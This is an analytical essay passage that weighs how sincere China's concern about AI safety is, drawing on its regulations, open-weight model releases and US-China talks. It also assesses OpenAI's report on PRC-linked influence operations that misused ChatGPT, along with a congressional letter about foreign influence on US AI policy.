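A government can express concern without acting on it, so its actions are a better guide to how much it cares. Since August 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to follow rules on training data and content, and since September 2025 it has required them to label what their systems produce. Complying takes companies time and money. But a party that censors the internet would want most of these rules anyway, and the 2023 rules require content to uphold "core socialist values". Limits on training or releasing the most powerful models would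 be stronger evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI.

Such limits would hurt Chinese companies that release open-weight models, because these releases win them customers and goodwill abroad. 周 praises Chinese companies for publishing the parameters of their strongest models, and reports that one of these, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws. Anthropic had kept an earlier version of Mythos from the public because of similar abilities. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government that fully accepted Qiushi's warning would have good reason to restrict these releases. The 2023 initiative instead asks developers to share AI on open-source terms. Beijing may simply believe that today's models are safe enough to share but later ones won't be.

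In talks, China has agreed to little that would require it to give anything up. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government had wanted to leave that decision to a machine. Using the incident channel announced in September 2026 could be harder, because a government that reported an accident would expose its own laboratories' failures and perhaps help its rival. That November, Bessent was still saying he hoped to build a channel for the two countries to notify each other of risks. If Chinese officials use it to report a serious accident in China, that will be much better evidence of concern than any essay.

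Beijing has already made its own laboratories wait for computing power in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. The published accounts of the 2026 talks include no commitment by Beijing to make a similar sacrifice for safety.

The Chinese government is probably sincere in its concern about AI safety but also using it tactically. Party publications warn Chinese readers about losing control of AI, and did so even when no talks with the United States were in prospect, which is hard to explain if the warnings are only meant to influence foreigners. But officials and party writers link the same concern to complaints about chip controls and American dominance. Foreign governments therefore have good reason to take China's fear of accidents seriously as a basis for talks, but much less reason to believe that safety requires them to sell China chips.

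### Covert operations in American debates

Diplomats speak openly for their government, so listeners can allow for its interests, which is harder when a speaker's ties to a government are hidden. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably operating from China, that the company banned.

OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon" and believes its operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and posted short comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

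The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The operators asked that the cartoons show Trump and never Xi. Their requests resembled the work of China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't identify their employer. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data.

Hardly anyone noticed either operation. OpenAI placed the second in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread, because it found no sign that the operation had reached beyond one platform. It also found no meaningful spread from the first. Most of the posts it identified in the tariff campaign drew little or no visible response. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) likewise reported that the campaigns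 didn't appear effective.

OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs enormous data centres and benefits if the public associates opposition to them with Beijing. One of the campaigns also attacked OpenAI. The company's finding that the posts failed is therefore more credible than its account of their strategic importance. Outsiders can't fully check the attribution, because only OpenAI can see what the operators typed.

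One operation tried to turn Americans against the buildings that AI needs, and the other tried to discredit American policy. Neither promoted cooperation or made the AI race look harmless. Beijing had publicly condemned such work in its 2023 initiative, which opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. China's diplomats may not have known about work done for provincial clients, but the contrast gives foreigners a reason to doubt how fully Beijing follows its own principles.

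On 21 July 2026, six Republican members of the House asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on AI policy. Their letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), cites OpenAI's report to support the concern that foreign-linked groups may be shaping American debates. It leaves out OpenAI's finding that the posts had almost no reach.

The letter relies more heavily on two reports by Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin. Bitcoin miners run data centres that use a lot of power, and several have converted sites to AI, so local opposition to data centres threatens their business too. This interest is a reason to check Lyman's evidence.

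Lyman's main allegations concern money. According to the letter, the China-based businessman Neville Roy Singham and a network of left-wing organisations have tried to influence American debates on AI. Financial records could confirm or refute this claim much more firmly than the wording of social media posts could. The letter also cites Fox News reports of a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, however, and the letter itself refers to "possible vulnerabilities" in disclosure law.

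The six members also asked whether organisations that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. American law requires people to register if they act for a foreign government or other foreign principal, for example at its request or under its direction, but not if they only agree with it.

Agreement is also poor evidence of influence. Suppose 100,000 Americans complain online about data centres and electricity bills, and Chinese operators run another 100 accounts that make the same complaint. Only about one in a thousand of the accounts making the complaint would belong to the operators. The real proportion is unknown, but OpenAI's description of the electricity campaign suggests that operators look for opinions that are already popular, so the people who share those opinions will usually have reached them on their own.

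People who want America and China to cooperate on AI include scientists who fear accidents and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who sought a channel with Beijing to discuss AI risks in the same month that he pressed Nvidia over its compliance with chip export rules. Showing that Beijing had influenced an advocate of cooperation would require evidence beyond the advocate's views, such as undisclosed payments, instructions, or a change of position after receiving money.
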